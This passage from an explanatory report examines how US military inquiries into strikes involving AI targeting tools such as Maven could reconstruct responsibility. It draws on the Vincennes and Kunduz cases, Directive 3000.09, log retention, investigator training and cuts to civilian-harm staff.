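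An older case shows the value of recording a system's output. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor compares the Minab strike to this event. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing and that Aegis had tracked it correctly. The Navy's inquiry therefore attributed the mistake to people under stress. It also recommended changing the display, because the crew had to work out from successive altitude readings whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without the tapes, investigators might have spent months looking for a radar fault.

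### Rules on traceability and understanding

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would give investigators some of what they need. It requires that the people who work with an AI-enabled weapon have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that the weapon's data sources, methods and documentation be open to audit. Operators must have controls they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The arrangement that led to the F-18's loss, in which "ready" could mean "fire", would be hard to defend under these rules.

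The directive leaves two gaps for investigators. It covers how people design, test and use weapons, but does not set how long the logs of a particular engagement must be kept. It also may not apply to Maven, which is not a weapon but planning software that helps people decide where to send weapons. Both gaps matter at Minab, where the missiles seem to have gone exactly where their operators sent them.

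*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The evidence available to investigators is also largely fixed by then. It is much easier to require in the contract that the contractor log every alert, keep old software versions and send engineers with security clearances to an inquiry than to negotiate these terms after a strike.

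### Who gets trained

The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy sorted staff into six groups by what they do with AI: senior leaders, people who oversee the delivery of AI tools, developers, people who represent users' needs to developers, technicians who support the tools in the field, and ordinary users. The strategy had no group for people who investigate failures. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce.

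Several kinds of specialist could contribute to an inquiry:

- *AI officers.* In December 2025 the US Army announced a career field in AI and machine learning, known as 49B. Officers could apply from January 2026, and those selected receive graduate-level training. Their main job is to build and run AI systems, but they could also advise an investigating officer who can't read the logs.
- *Testers.* The Pentagon's operational test office examines how systems perform in realistic conditions, so its reports may describe a weakness years before it kills anyone. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half of its staff.
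- *Lawyers.* Military lawyers review new weapons before use and advise commanders on targets. They know what a commander had a duty to check, but may need help to understand what the software could check.
- *Targeting officers.* Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, described targeting as a dying career field and could barely find people for it in 2017, according to The Decoder. An inquiry into a bad target needs these people too, and they should not be the ones who approved it.

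Britain's accident investigators are more independent, because the Defence Accident Investigation Branch belongs to a safety authority separate from the commands operating the equipment. Britain is also bound by treaty to review new weapons, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Since November 2024, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, has required senior officers to take named responsibility for how their organisations use AI. Investigators therefore know whom to interview first, though that officer may not be able to explain a model's output.

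Australia's army teaches with the Tornado case. The first lesson in The Cove's account is that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. The F-18 case would make a better exercise for investigators. An instructor could hand out the director's order and the launch record, withhold the setting that had left the batteries in automatic mode, and pass only the trainees who ask for it.

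Users also need a version of this training. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Hawley's experience suggests that a classroom warning won't be enough. Crews would need regular practice with false alarms mixed into normal work, and commanders who don't penalise them for stopping to check.

### The people who investigate civilian deaths

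By 2025 the United States had begun to build a profession for investigating harm to civilians. The Pentagon had adopted a plan in 2022 with 133 actions, including hiring specialists, building a shared database of incidents and opening a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed cutting or closing the centre, and other offices stopped work without waiting for a decision.

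The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate the Minab strike. By May 2026, US forces had used 13,629 munitions, and Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. Airwars, a British monitoring group, had recorded hundreds of incidents.

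If 1% of those munitions led to a credible report of civilian harm, and a basic inquiry took one person two weeks, the 136 cases would occupy a single investigator for more than five years. A team of ten would finish in about six months, but by then units would have moved on and some of the logs might be gone.

Even before the cuts, officials in 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire and train qualified people, they told the DoD Inspector General. Personnel records had no code for finding people with the right skills, and the department had no career track to keep them. The plan would have created both, but not before the end of 2025. The inspector general warned that the department may not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have, and asked for a plan to fix this. The official in charge of policy did not agree that one was necessary.

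The Pentagon has developed an AI assistant for assessing where civilians are. It cut the time for an assessment by 97% in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept, which would reduce ten hours to 18 minutes. That could make it practical to assess many more targets before a strike. But if an assistant draws on a record that still lists a school as a barracks, it will produce the wrong answer faster. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, not that a machine makes the decision instead of a person.

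### Whether commanders answer for the software

Many officers would say that none of this changes who is responsible. A commander who orders a strike answers for it whatever the software did, much as a ship's captain answers for a grounding that happens while the captain is asleep. This rule gives victims somebody to hold to account without waiting for experts to study a contractor's code. It also stops commanders from blaming a computer and gives them a reason to demand better tools and more time.

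But the law usually judges commanders on what they knew or should have known, which depends on technical facts such as which alerts reached them. Without those facts, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The tactical director in the F-18 case fits this description, and a reprimand would not have separated "ready" from "fire" in the system.

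Commanders can take responsibility for the outcome at once by admitting what happened, compensating the victims and suspending the procedure that failed. Punishing individuals should wait for technical findings. US forces came fairly close to this after one of their gunship crews attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The US commander in the country acknowledged the mistake within days. About seven months after the attack, the military released a redacted report of some 3,000 pages. Investigators had found that the aircraft's targeting system had pointed to an empty field, that the crew then picked out the hospital from a description of a different building, and that staff at a headquarters had the hospital's coordinates but did not recognise them in time. The military disciplined 16 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital,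 objected that the military had investigated itself, but the report gave the charity a detailed account to dispute.

Investigators could determine some of the responsibility for Minab without Maven's logs. Ordinary documents should show who reduced the civilian-harm teams, who set the pace of the first day, and whether anyone ordered the optional check on the accuracy of the target intelligence. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked for similar facts, including what procedures exist for reviewing a target once an analyst has raised a concern (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

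In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects that finding. To decide whether any individual committed a crime, investigators would also have to establish who saw the warnings, what the screen showed them and what they did next.
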